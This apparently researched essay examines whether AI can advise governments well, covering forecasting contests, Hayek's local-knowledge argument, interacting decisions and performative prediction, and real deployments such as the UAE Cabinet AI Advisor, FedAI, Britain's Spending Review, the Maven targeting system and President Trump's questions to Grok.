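AI forecasters have also made money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reported a 6% gain since June on a portfolio that started at $100,000. Trading is a demanding test because a trader profits only where the market is wrong. But people whose bots lost money have less reason to tell a journalist about it, so a few reported gains don't show how well AI traders do on average.

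### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades rather than suddenly, and that people and organisations will mostly keep control. These contests partly test their prediction that AI would be unable to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A reader on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quoted them as saying this was especially likely against teams of people with simple automated tools.

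A tie doesn't refute this prediction. The Metaculus Pros most closely match the people it describes, because they are skilled and could discuss their forecasts. The bots haven't yet beaten the Pros as a team. On ForecastBench, Cassi's lead on market questions is small, and the human forecasts are old. AI won more clearly in the Cup, but against individuals.

None of these contests was limited to geopolitics. The Metaculus questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and what petrol would cost in April. A bot that was excellent at such questions and mediocre at elections could still have a good average score. A proper test would give a current human team and AI systems only geopolitical questions, with enough questions to rule out luck.

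*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that events have already falsified the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. For forecasting, "already" is too strong, but "soon" is plausible because the bot team's score rose from −20 to almost zero in about a year. The trend could also stop there if people and bots are both near the limit of what anyone can predict, since neither could then do much better than the other.

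Even if AI forecasters only match professionals in accuracy, they could give more decision-makers access to good forecasts, since many more could consult an AI than could hire ten professionals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The Metaculus bots took at most 90 minutes and could answer at any time.

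### How broad the ability is

The Metaculus questions covered 17 categories, including geopolitics, economics, health, climate, law, space and sport, and the same bots answered questions in all of them. Most of the bots' makers hadn't trained a separate model for each subject. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

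Metaculus's own bots show how simple that process can be. The program searches the news and gives the results to a model along with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt asks the model to write down

- how much time is left before the outcome is known,
- what will happen if nothing changes,
- a scenario in which the answer is no, and
- a scenario in which the answer is yes.

The model then gives a probability. The program repeats this five times and combines the answers. Metaculus ran it with many models, and the best version, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173 in the spring contest.

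Doing more general reasoning also helped the models. When Metaculus ran eight models in two settings, all eight scored higher in the one that let them reason for longer before answering. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, on a scale where the average contestant gets zero.

Specialist companies improve on general models by adding data and better research steps. Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their track records to decide which ones its system should use. The advantage may not last long, since Astral Codex Ten puts general models about six months behind specialised ones.

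This is good evidence of breadth in one kind of advice, estimating the chance of a well-defined event in the near future. An average over 17 categories could still hide a subject the bots forecast poorly. Contest questions also need a clear answer by a fixed date, which many decisions don't have. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike its clients' questions, which are about unprecedented situations with little data.

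A forecast is also only part of the advice a decision-maker needs. Suppose putting up a flood barrier costs a city €3 million and prevents €10 million of damage if the river floods. The city should put it up when the chance of a flood is above 30%. If an adviser says 50% when the true chance is 60%, the city still makes the right decision. If the adviser says 25% when the true chance is 35%, the city wrongly leaves the barrier down. Both errors add the same amount to the expected Brier score.

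The contests also don't test whether people make better decisions after seeing a forecast. A doctor might ignore good advice, and a shopkeeper might apply it badly. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the advice to some doctors or shopkeepers and not to others, then compare the patients' health or the shops' profits.

### Forecasting decisions that affect each other

There is much less evidence that AI can advise well on decisions in several domains jointly than that it can advise well in each domain separately. A system can forecast every event well without modeling how the events are connected.

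Suppose a tram line and a housing project each have a 50% chance of being finished by 2030, and the city wants to know the chance that both will be. If they depend on the same government grant, either both or neither will be finished, so the chance is 50%. If they compete for the only available builders and just one can be finished, it is zero. If they are independent, it is 25%. An adviser who forecasts 50% for each project separately gets the same Brier score in all three cases.

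To tell these cases apart, the city can ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance that the homes will be finished if the tram is. The answers would be 100%, zero and 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant.

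Newer systems may do better. Forecasting experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at forecasting than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. A new benchmark was a few months away.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker who wants to know what a decision will cause. Take a central bank that is deciding whether to cut interest rates, with these invented chances of a recession:

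| | Weak economy | Strong economy |
|---|---|---|
| If the bank cuts rates | 50% | 5% |
| If it doesn't | 60% | 10% |

A cut lowers the risk in both columns. Suppose the economy is weak half of the time, and the bank cuts rates in 80% of weak periods but only 20% of strong ones. Most cuts then happen in weak periods, and a recession follows 41% of all cuts but only 20% of decisions not to cut. An adviser could report both figures accurately, and a minister who read them as cause and effect would oppose cuts even though they reduce the risk.

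An adviser that knew the state of the economy could avoid the mistake by comparing the two rows within each column. In practice, officials often act on information that isn't in the data, so the adviser would have to work out both why they acted and what happened next.

Evidence about this ability is also hard to collect. If a city asks what would happen with and without the tram, it will see only one of the two outcomes, and nobody can score the other forecast. Prediction markets have the same difficulty and must refund bets when the condition doesn't come true. In the earlier example of three projects and two districts, the city can build only one of the eight possible plans, so nobody could score the adviser's forecasts for the other seven.

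Companies already promote their systems for questions about related events. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes tools that can check assumptions about several such events, such as the oil price and the war in the Middle East. A buyer could test part of that claim by asking for the probability of each combination, such as war with expensive oil and war with cheap oil, and scoring the forecasts over many cases. This would show whether the system can predict which events tend to occur together, but not whether it can predict the effects of a new policy.

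## What could stop a system from advising well on everything?

AI systems now forecast many public events about as well as professionals, using news, data series and market prices. But an AI system advising a city would also need facts that nobody has published. A bus driver, for example, may know which stop floods first, and the transport department may never have asked.

### Hayek's objection and Lange's reply

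Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, raised this problem as an objection to central economic planning. He allowed that a board of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics can't convey these facts to the board, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision.

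Hayek thought prices solved much of the problem. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, although most never learn why. Each manufacturer combines what he knows about his own factory with one number that reflects conditions everywhere else.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, argued in the 1930s that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that he would now give the equations to a computer and have the answer in under a second. He considered the market an old, slow calculating device, but accepted that some problems would be too large for any computer. He also thought long-term investment needed planning, because current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes.

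Lange's reply deals with the calculation, which Hayek had already granted is a matter of logic once all the data are in one place. Hayek's main objection was that the data never get there, so a faster computer would still have no record of the half-empty steamer.

Language models do more to weaken this objection. The shipper can tell a chatbot about the steamer in ordinary words, including details that no official form has a field for. Hayek himself wrote that others could use a person's local knowledge with that person's "active coöperation". But the shipper still has to recognize that a detail matters and be willing to share it.

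### When headquarters should decide

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models what might follow if AI could collect local knowledge on a large scale. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a chain. Each party can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. Whoever owns a café controls it. Ownership also affects effort, because a manager who owns her café can still profit from what she has learned if her dealings with headquarters break down.

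The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join the business. Two numbers then matter. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, compares what that effort is worth if she works alone with what it is worth if she and headquarters run her café together. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

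λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also works harder as an owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

The answer changes if managers can't pass on their local knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café it doesn't know how to run, so the managers should own the cafés. This is Hayek's argument, restated in the model's terms. AI reverses the conclusion by turning the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can own, so the first condition applies again.

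AI could also increase the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can process K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ must exceed 12 if headquarters can follow 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can follow 50, and 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

The model assumes that AI can capture local knowledge, so it isn't evidence that AI will. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence partly from older technology. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Selling cookies is a favourable case because the till records most of what headquarters needs to know, whereas a child-protection office has no comparable record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage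 in rare situations with little past data, though they think it would shrink as AI improves.

Goldfarb points out in a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that head office has unspoken knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while its manual already spells out many of the local decisions. An AI system that captured head office's skills could help a café owner manage without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move this way, but still expect the centre to have the advantage where the cafés' decisions strongly affect one another. If all three are right that AI can make such knowledge portable, Hayek's barrier gets lower, but this alone doesn't determine who ends up deciding.

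### False reports and lost knowledge

An adviser that relies on reports from lower-level officials gives those officials a reason to slant them. For example, a city might divide €12 million for road repairs between two districts in proportion to the damage each reports. Each district has €10 million of damage, so honest reports would bring them €6 million each. If one claims €20 million and the other reports honestly, the first gets €8 million and the second gets €4 million. A more capable adviser would divide the money just as badly if it believed the reports.

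The usual remedy is to check what districts report. If a lie gains a district €2 million and auditors catch one lie in ten, the penalty has to exceed €20 million to make lying unprofitable. If satellite images or repair crews' photographs let auditors catch half of all lies, the penalty only has to exceed €4 million. An adviser that combines many sources suits this work, because a district can falsify its own report more easily than somebody else's photograph. Checking works less well for facts that only the district can observe, such as how hard its staff are working.

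People may also stop learning things the adviser depends on. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager who doesn't own her café has less reason to study local tastes. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* uses a mathematical model to describe a similar effect on a whole society. In it, a good decision requires both general knowledge that everyone shares and knowledge of one's own situation, and people who work to learn about their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge. AI recommendations replace some of that work, and the better they are, the less people gain from learning for themselves, as MIT's summary of the research explains. The shared knowledge then shrinks. This result is theoretical and nobody has yet measured such a decline, but a city could guard against one by paying some staff to keep investigating problems independently.

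### How predictable are people's lives?

An adviser with honest and complete reports still has to predict what happens next. Predictions about individual lives have stayed poor despite a great deal of data.

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, collected predictions from 160 research teams. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 US families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

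- the child's school grades,
- the child's perseverance, or "grit",
- whether the family had been through an eviction,
- whether the household was short of basic necessities ("material hardship"),
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, using R², the same measure as in Google's Earth AI tests. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%. A simple model did nearly as well as the best entries with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education, and the outcome itself, or a close proxy, at age nine.

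The entries were also very similar. Even the two that differed most were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth, which suggests that the teams lacked information more than technique. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the errors partly to the long gap between the data and the outcomes, during which many chance events went unrecorded.

Those results are nine years old and cover six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were still hard to predict. Even for the most predictable ones, this complex procedure usually predicted little better than a very simple one. The six original outcomes were therefore not unusually hard to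 predict, though the researchers used standard methods and no language models.

A Dutch contest, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), did include newer methods. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models learned from a survey of 987 people and others from government registers on about 4 million.

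| Best model | Share of new parents it identified | Share of its predicted parents who had a child | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Registers | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

F1 combines the two percentages into one score with a maximum of 1. Both winning models used decision trees. On the registers, a language model and another neural network that learned from sequences of life events each scored 0.57, slightly below the winner.

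The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because more of the people in the survey had children. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model was still more accurate. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, and a model that used only this answer scored 0.64. So the most useful fact was something people knew about themselves, as Hayek might have expected, but a questionnaire was enough to collect it.

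Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were partly random. Even a model with all the other relevant information in the simulation scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on a population like the survey's. The real models scored lower, so better data or methods could still help. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since the register model improved little beyond about 100,000 people. *LifeSentence* (2026) offers another approach, a language model adapted to life histories written as text.

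But many decisions don't require predictions about individuals. If each of 5,000 households has an independent 30% chance of using a new tram, nobody can say which ones will, but the total will almost certainly be between 1,400 and 1,600, which is accurate enough to order the trams. The errors stop cancelling out if something affects every household at once, such as a jump in fuel prices. Averages are also much less help to a judge or a social worker, who has to decide about one person. For such uses, Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check first whether a complex model is more accurate than a simple one or than the experts they already have.

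### Twenty decisions, a million plans

To advise on many decisions together, a system must search through possible plans as well as make predictions. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer that scores a million plans a second could check all of them in about a second. It would need about 13 days for 40 decisions and more than 36,000 years for 60.

When each decision affects only a few others, the adviser can often avoid most of this work. If the 20 decisions fall into five groups of four, with no effects between groups, the adviser can solve each group separately, which takes 5 × 16 = 80 checks. If the decisions concern 20 sites along a tram line, and each site affects only its neighbours, the adviser can work along the line one site at a time. At each site, it keeps the best plan so far that ends in "yes" and the best that ends in "no", and discards the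 rest. This takes four small calculations for each of the 19 links, or 76 in all, and still finds the best plan.

Hayek described another shortcut, which is to attach a value to each scarce resource and adjust plans one at a time. He wrote that even a single mind with all the data would do this rather than reconsider every connection after each small change. A city could do something similar by charging every department for the land it uses.

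When any decision can affect any other, no known fast method always finds the best plan, but a good plan is usually enough for a city. A lack of evidence would probably limit the adviser before a lack of computing power did, because the adviser has to know how decisions affect each other before it can add up the effects. Twenty decisions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few cities have evidence on more than a handful of these.

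### Advice that changes what it predicts

If a traffic adviser predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and the jam may never form. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction changes the outcome it is about.

Suppose the actual traffic delay in minutes is 30 − p/2, where p is the delay the adviser announces. If it announces 30 minutes, the delay is 15. The developer updates the adviser to announce 15, and the delay rises to 22.5. After the next update, the delay is 18.75, and with further updates it settles at 20, where the announced and actual delays match. Updating fails if drivers respond more strongly, for example if the delay is 30 − 1.5p. An announcement of 12 would then be correct, but an announcement of 13 leads to a delay of 10.5, and later updates lead to delays of 14.25 and then 8.6, with the swings continuing to grow.

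An adviser that knows how drivers respond can calculate the 12 directly. Better models of people's reactions would solve many such cases, but they don't help when any of several forecasts would come true if the adviser made it. For example, a bank might survive unless its customers panic. If a widely trusted adviser says that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If the adviser says that it is safe, it survives. Either forecast would get a perfect Brier score, so scoring the adviser on accuracy wouldn't favor one over the other. Whoever controls the adviser could then decide whether the bank survives without making a false prediction.

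### Targets that stop working

An adviser also needs a measure of success, and the measure is rarely the thing people care about. A city that asks for the shortest average time to repair a pothole may get a plan that fixes the small holes and ignores the deep ones, since unrepaired holes don't enter the average. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

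The problem appears even if nobody cheats and the errors are random. In a simple example, the true values of plans typically differ from the average by 1 point, and an adviser's scores are typically wrong by 1 point. If the adviser picks the highest-scoring of eight plans, that plan will seem about 2 points better than average but really be about 1 point better. If it picks from a million plans, the winner will seem 6.9 points better but really be 3.4 points better. The larger search finds a better plan, but the adviser overestimates it by about 3.5 points instead of 1.

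These figures assume independent errors that follow a bell curve. If a few plans have enormous errors, a longer search is more likely to pick one of them, and most of the real gain can disappear. The city can protect itself by discounting high scores and judging the winning plan on a second measure that the adviser wasn't trying to improve. In the pothole case, an inspector could count the deep holes that remain.

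### Waiting for the result

Some proposals have to be tried, and trials take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that choose ideas to test. An agent's skill β runs from 0, for random choice, to 1, for always choosing the best idea available. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, the chance of choosing a useful one is

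β + (1 − β)r

When 5% of ideas are useful (r), an agent whose skill at choosing ideas (β) is 0.9 finds useful ones about six times as fast as an agent whose skill is 0.1. However rare useful ideas become, the advantage can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times. Skill at choosing also doesn't speed up testing. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

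Luuk assumes that intelligence doesn't shorten a test, which is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. A capable adviser might design a quicker trial, run twenty at once, or find a city that has already tried the idea. None of these would show within a year how a new kind of housing affects children's earnings as adults. The adviser could use the children's school grades as an early sign, but then it would be aiming at a substitute measure again.

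### What better AI and better data could ease

More capable AI would help most with searching for plans. It could find structure that reduces a large problem to a smaller one, predict how drivers will react to an announcement, and notice when a target rewards the wrong thing. Better data would help most with local knowledge and false reports, and somewhat with predicting life outcomes, as the question about intentions did in the Netherlands. Estimating how decisions affect each other needs both better data from trials and more capable AI to interpret it.

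Neither would remove the chance in conception or make a child grow up faster. Nor would either settle disagreements about values. Hayek wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and an adviser could ask them. But even complete answers may not produce a decision. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank a tram, new homes and a park:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
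|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Tram | Homes | Park |
| Group 2 | Homes | Park | Tram |
| Group 3 | Park | Tram | Homes |

A city is choosing between a tram, new homes and a park. Two-thirds of the voters prefer the tram to the homes, two-thirds prefer the homes to the park, and two-thirds prefer the park to the tram. Even if an AI adviser knows every voter's preferences, any project it recommends would lose a vote against one of the others. The city needs a rule for choosing, and people can disagree about the rule too.

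An adviser could still narrow the disagreement. In the first example of the tram, the homes and the substation, putting everything in East is the best plan unless a housing point counts for more than 1.5 transport points. If every councillor's figure is below 1.5, they can approve the plan without agreeing on the figure. If some say 1 and others say 2, the adviser has shown that they need to debate whether the figure is above 1.5, but it can't settle that by calculation.

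## Where do governments and firms already use one system for many decisions?

Governments have begun to consult AI on many kinds of decisions, though no one has yet shown that it can advise well on connected decisions. The United Arab Emirates has launched an AI adviser for its Cabinet. British officials have used AI to analyse departments' bids for public money, and a US president reportedly questioned a chatbot for hours in the Oval Office. Officials often announce what such a system is for, but they rarely publish how often decision-makers followed its advice or what happened when they did.

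### An AI adviser for the Emirati Cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. The system would analyse these bodies' decisions immediately and give technical advice in every sector. If carried out in full, the plan would have one system advising ministries and state-owned firms at the same time.

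UAE ministers began using the "Cabinet AI Advisor" after the Cabinet launched it on 2 September 2026. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes 32 AI assistants that analyse policies, laws and strategies, assess their likely impact, compare them with practice in other countries and make recommendations. They also check whether officials carry out decisions. The system came later than the one Sheikh Mohammed promised for January and has a different name, and it is unclear whether the two are the same. It is also unclear whether any company board has an AI adviser yet.

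The assistants probably read confidential Cabinet papers, since the government says their design keeps what ministers present confidential. Khaleej Times doesn't name the company that supplies the underlying model.

Supporters of the system say it can advise on several sectors together. The state news agency, WAM (2026), quoted Yaser Alshehhi, an AI strategy expert, as saying that a key capability was connecting the effects of decisions in different sectors. His example was a transport policy that also affects the economy, infrastructure and society. Alshehhi is taking part in a government programme for national experts. He spoke nine days after the system's launch and was describing what it should do.

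Having 32 assistants could make it harder to give joint advice. If each one covers its own subject, somebody has to consider how the subjects in each of 496 pairs affect each other. In the *Silo-Bench* tests, teams of AI agents did worse than a single agent when each member held only part of the data. The Emirati assistants may avoid this problem by sharing all their information, or they may divide the work by task instead of by subject.

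At the same September meeting, the Cabinet approved a separate system for issuing decisions with the support of AI agents and the Cabinet AI Advisor. Khaleej Times reports that the system is meant to keep work continuous and make decisions swiftly. This could mean that software prepares the paperwork for decisions ministers have already made, or that it issues routine decisions between meetings. The second would give the system far more influence. The experts WAM quoted said AI would not replace ministers' judgement, but one of them, Mohammed Alketbi, expected AI to move from supporting decisions to helping carry them out.

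Nearly all of this information comes from the government, or from national newspapers reporting its statements. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports figures including 308 million digital transactions in a year and 92% customer satisfaction with priority services. These figures describe the government's existing digital services in the year before the Cabinet AI Advisor began work, so they don't measure its effect. To judge the adviser, an outsider would need to know how many recommendations it made, how many of them ministers rejected, and how the accepted ones turned out.

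### FedAI and its single gateway

On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a much larger project, FedAI, a platform on which federal bodies can develop and run AI agents. It also approved a strategy with five main targets, which WAM (2026) reported:

- AI agents should support 50% of government operations, services and procedures.
- The government should train 80,000 federal employees.
- At least 90% of the agents' models and systems should run on secure government infrastructure.
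- Carrying out operations and developing strategies should take at least 50% less time.
- The quality and accuracy of government outputs should improve by 90%.

Sheikh Mohammed set the first target in April 2026 with a two-year deadline, according to Gulf News, so it is due around April 2028. The government could check its training numbers and processing times fairly easily, but it would need to define the accuracy target before checking it. If 80% of outputs are correct today, raising that figure by 90% would give an impossible 152%, while removing 90% of the errors would give 98%.

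FedAI differs from a single adviser because it is a shared platform with several suppliers. WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى* names the first 17 partners. They include the Emirati companies G42, Etisalat and du, the American companies Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM, and Canada's Cohere. A health ministry and a transport ministry could both use FedAI but get their advice from different models, with nothing to ensure that the advice is compatible.

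Government bodies share the National AI Gateway, a single point of access where they can find approved suppliers, available products and the technical requirements for using them. WAM presents it as an orderly alternative to officials' unregulated use of online tools. Whoever approves the suppliers is a controller, because they can decide which models ministries may use. If ministries' questions also pass through the gateway, its operators might be able to see what every ministry asks, but they would see much less if it is mainly a catalogue.

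FedAI can also host open-weight models, whose published parameters let the government run them on its own computers, where a foreign company can't switch them off. The government will still depend on outside companies for skills. Two days after the Cabinet meeting, it named nine companies that will help train federal staff, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). Seven of the nine are also among the 17 FedAI partners, so many employees will learn to use AI agents from companies that supply those agents.

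The government plans to launch Mira, a "concierge agent" for everyone who uses its services, in March 2027. The Cabinet has told all federal bodies to connect their services to it. People already complete 308 million digital transactions a year, so Mira could quickly become widely used. If it handled a tenth of those transactions and made a serious mistake in one in a thousand, it would make about 30,800 such mistakes a year.

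### Britain's Spending Review

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an article in the New Statesman, reports that an Act of Parliament already contained text from a language model when a newspaper reported in April 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to use AI to write laws. A British official told Dunn of being tempted to reply that Britain "got there first". Parliament still had to pass the Act, and a few sentences of AI text could be trivial or could change somebody's rights.

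The Spending Review of June 2025 is a better example of one process that covers many domains. In a spending review, ministers compete for money for housing, schools, hospitals, border control and everything else the state does. Dunn reports that the government used AI to analyse the departments' bids, so the system had information from many departments, unlike a transport model or a medical chatbot.

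Its influence depends on what "analyse" meant. A program that ranked the bids could have changed where billions of pounds went, even if ministers changed some of the rankings, while one that only checked the arithmetic in each bid would have had little influence. A program that summarised the bids would have had more influence than the arithmetic checker but less than the ranking program, because a minister who read only the summary wouldn't know what it left out.

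To give joint advice, a system that analyses all the bids must also estimate how they affect each other. For example, a health department might ask for more hospital beds while another department asks for more home care for elderly people. Each bid might look worthwhile separately, but better home care would let some patients leave hospital sooner, so the hospitals would need fewer new beds. A joint adviser would account for that and might recommend a smaller hospital budget. Dunn doesn't report that the government's software did anything like this.

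Dunn describes many smaller uses too. Officials use AI to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings, and AI writes parts of some speeches in the House of Commons. The Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its decisions on interest rates. An employee of one contractor told Dunn that the government uses the company's products to analyse new education and defence policies. These are separate products, but Dunn says they all rely on models from the United States or China. He argues that Britain is therefore handing political power to technology it doesn't control.

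He interviewed dozens of people, most of whom asked him not to name them. Some are current officials who could know what happens in private meetings, but readers can't check their motives. His evidence that officials use AI in many parts of government is stronger than his evidence that AI has changed particular decisions. He gives no example of a department that got more or less money because of the software.

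The savings are also forecasts. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said in 2024 that AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and a minister later spoke of a £45 billion "jackpot". Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Keir Starmer, prime minister at the time of the Spending Review, had warned that any savings would require painfully rebuilding parts of the state.

Some of the influence from AI may go to the government officials who champion it. Dunn describes a struggle in Whitehall in which these officials can gain power as ministers rely on AI more. One adviser told him they were of "a higher calibre" than the average civil servant. Their position resembles that of Project Cybersyn's team, whose members gained influence in Chile because they ran the telex network.

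### Maven and 5,000 targets a day

The US military's Maven Smart System combines far more kinds of data than the British or Emirati systems are known to use. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* describes Maven as a network of systems led by the data company Palantir, with Microsoft, Amazon and other companies also involved. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and dozens of other sources. Software trained on large sets of images identifies military objects, and the AI Asset Tasking Recommender suggests options for striking them.

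Maven advises only on defence, but it may consider many defence decisions together. An aircraft can't attack two targets at the same moment, so a good plan has to take all the targets and aircraft into account at once. If Maven does this, it solves the same kind of problem as an airline assigning crews to flights. If it only lists the possible weapons for each target separately, an officer still has to combine the choices into a plan.

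The best-known figure about Maven's effect is that "targeting output" rose from fewer than 100 a day before the system to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 war with Iran. Savage Minds credits this to remarks made to the magazine Wired by one official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. "Output" might count targets the system proposed, targets officers approved, or something else, and these numbers could be very different.

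Even so, at 5,000 targets a day, people may have little time to check each one. A new target arrives about every 17 seconds. Examining each for five minutes would take 417 hours of work each day, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. Savage Minds says that a handful of operators can now do in seconds what once took thousands of personnel. A handful of people couldn't spend five minutes on every target, so either many more people check the results later or most targets get very little examination.

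A larger number of targets also isn't evidence of better decisions. To show that decisions had improved, the military would have to publish how many targets the software identified correctly and how many of its mistakes people caught. Members of Congress have raised two cases that concern AI mistakes and whether people catch them. In one, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Before it did so, officials found that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. In the other, critics allege that excessive reliance on AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* Neither account identifies Maven as the cause.

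China's "smart courts" also use AI within one domain. According to Savage Minds, software analyzes the case file and gives the judge similar past rulings and a recommended outcome. The aim is to make decisions more uniform, which also leaves each judge with less discretion. One change to such software could affect many more people than a mistake by one judge.

### President Trump's questions to Grok

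Ministries usually spend months buying a system like Maven, but a head of government can consult a chatbot without any preparation. In December 2025 President Donald Trump met Elon Musk at the White House and spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. The story first appeared in *What Trump Has Built*, Cortellessa's (2026) profile of the president in TIME. *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (International Business Times UK, 2026) attributes it to one official who was in the room.

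Trump asked Grok about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok described Maduro as a repressive ruler with very little public support and predicted that many Venezuelans would be glad to see him fall. US forces captured him on 3 January 2026. *Dezvăluire Time*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, notes that TIME's account does not indicate that Grok recommended the capture.

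No evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. The United States was already attacking Venezuelan boats that it accused of carrying drugs, and Trump may have made up his mind before the meeting. Showing that Grok influenced him would require evidence that he was undecided before the conversation or changed the plan after it. A chatbot's answer can also make a leader more confident in a decision he has already made, which matters if doubt would have made him wait or ask someone else.

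Many Venezuelans did celebrate, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". But the forecast was easy, because "many" could mean a small share of a country with tens of millions of people. It also gave no probability, so nobody can give it a Brier score. As the official described it, the answer left out much of what a president would need to know, such as how Venezuela's army would respond and who would govern afterwards. If one easy success leads a president to trust the chatbot on harder questions, its influence will grow faster than the evidence that its advice is good.

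### The request for the president's chats

On 28 October 2026, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump to ask whether the story was true. They argue that, under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the United States owns any question the president or his staff put to a chatbot in the course of their duties, as well as the answer (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They name Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, so their request covers much more than one meeting.

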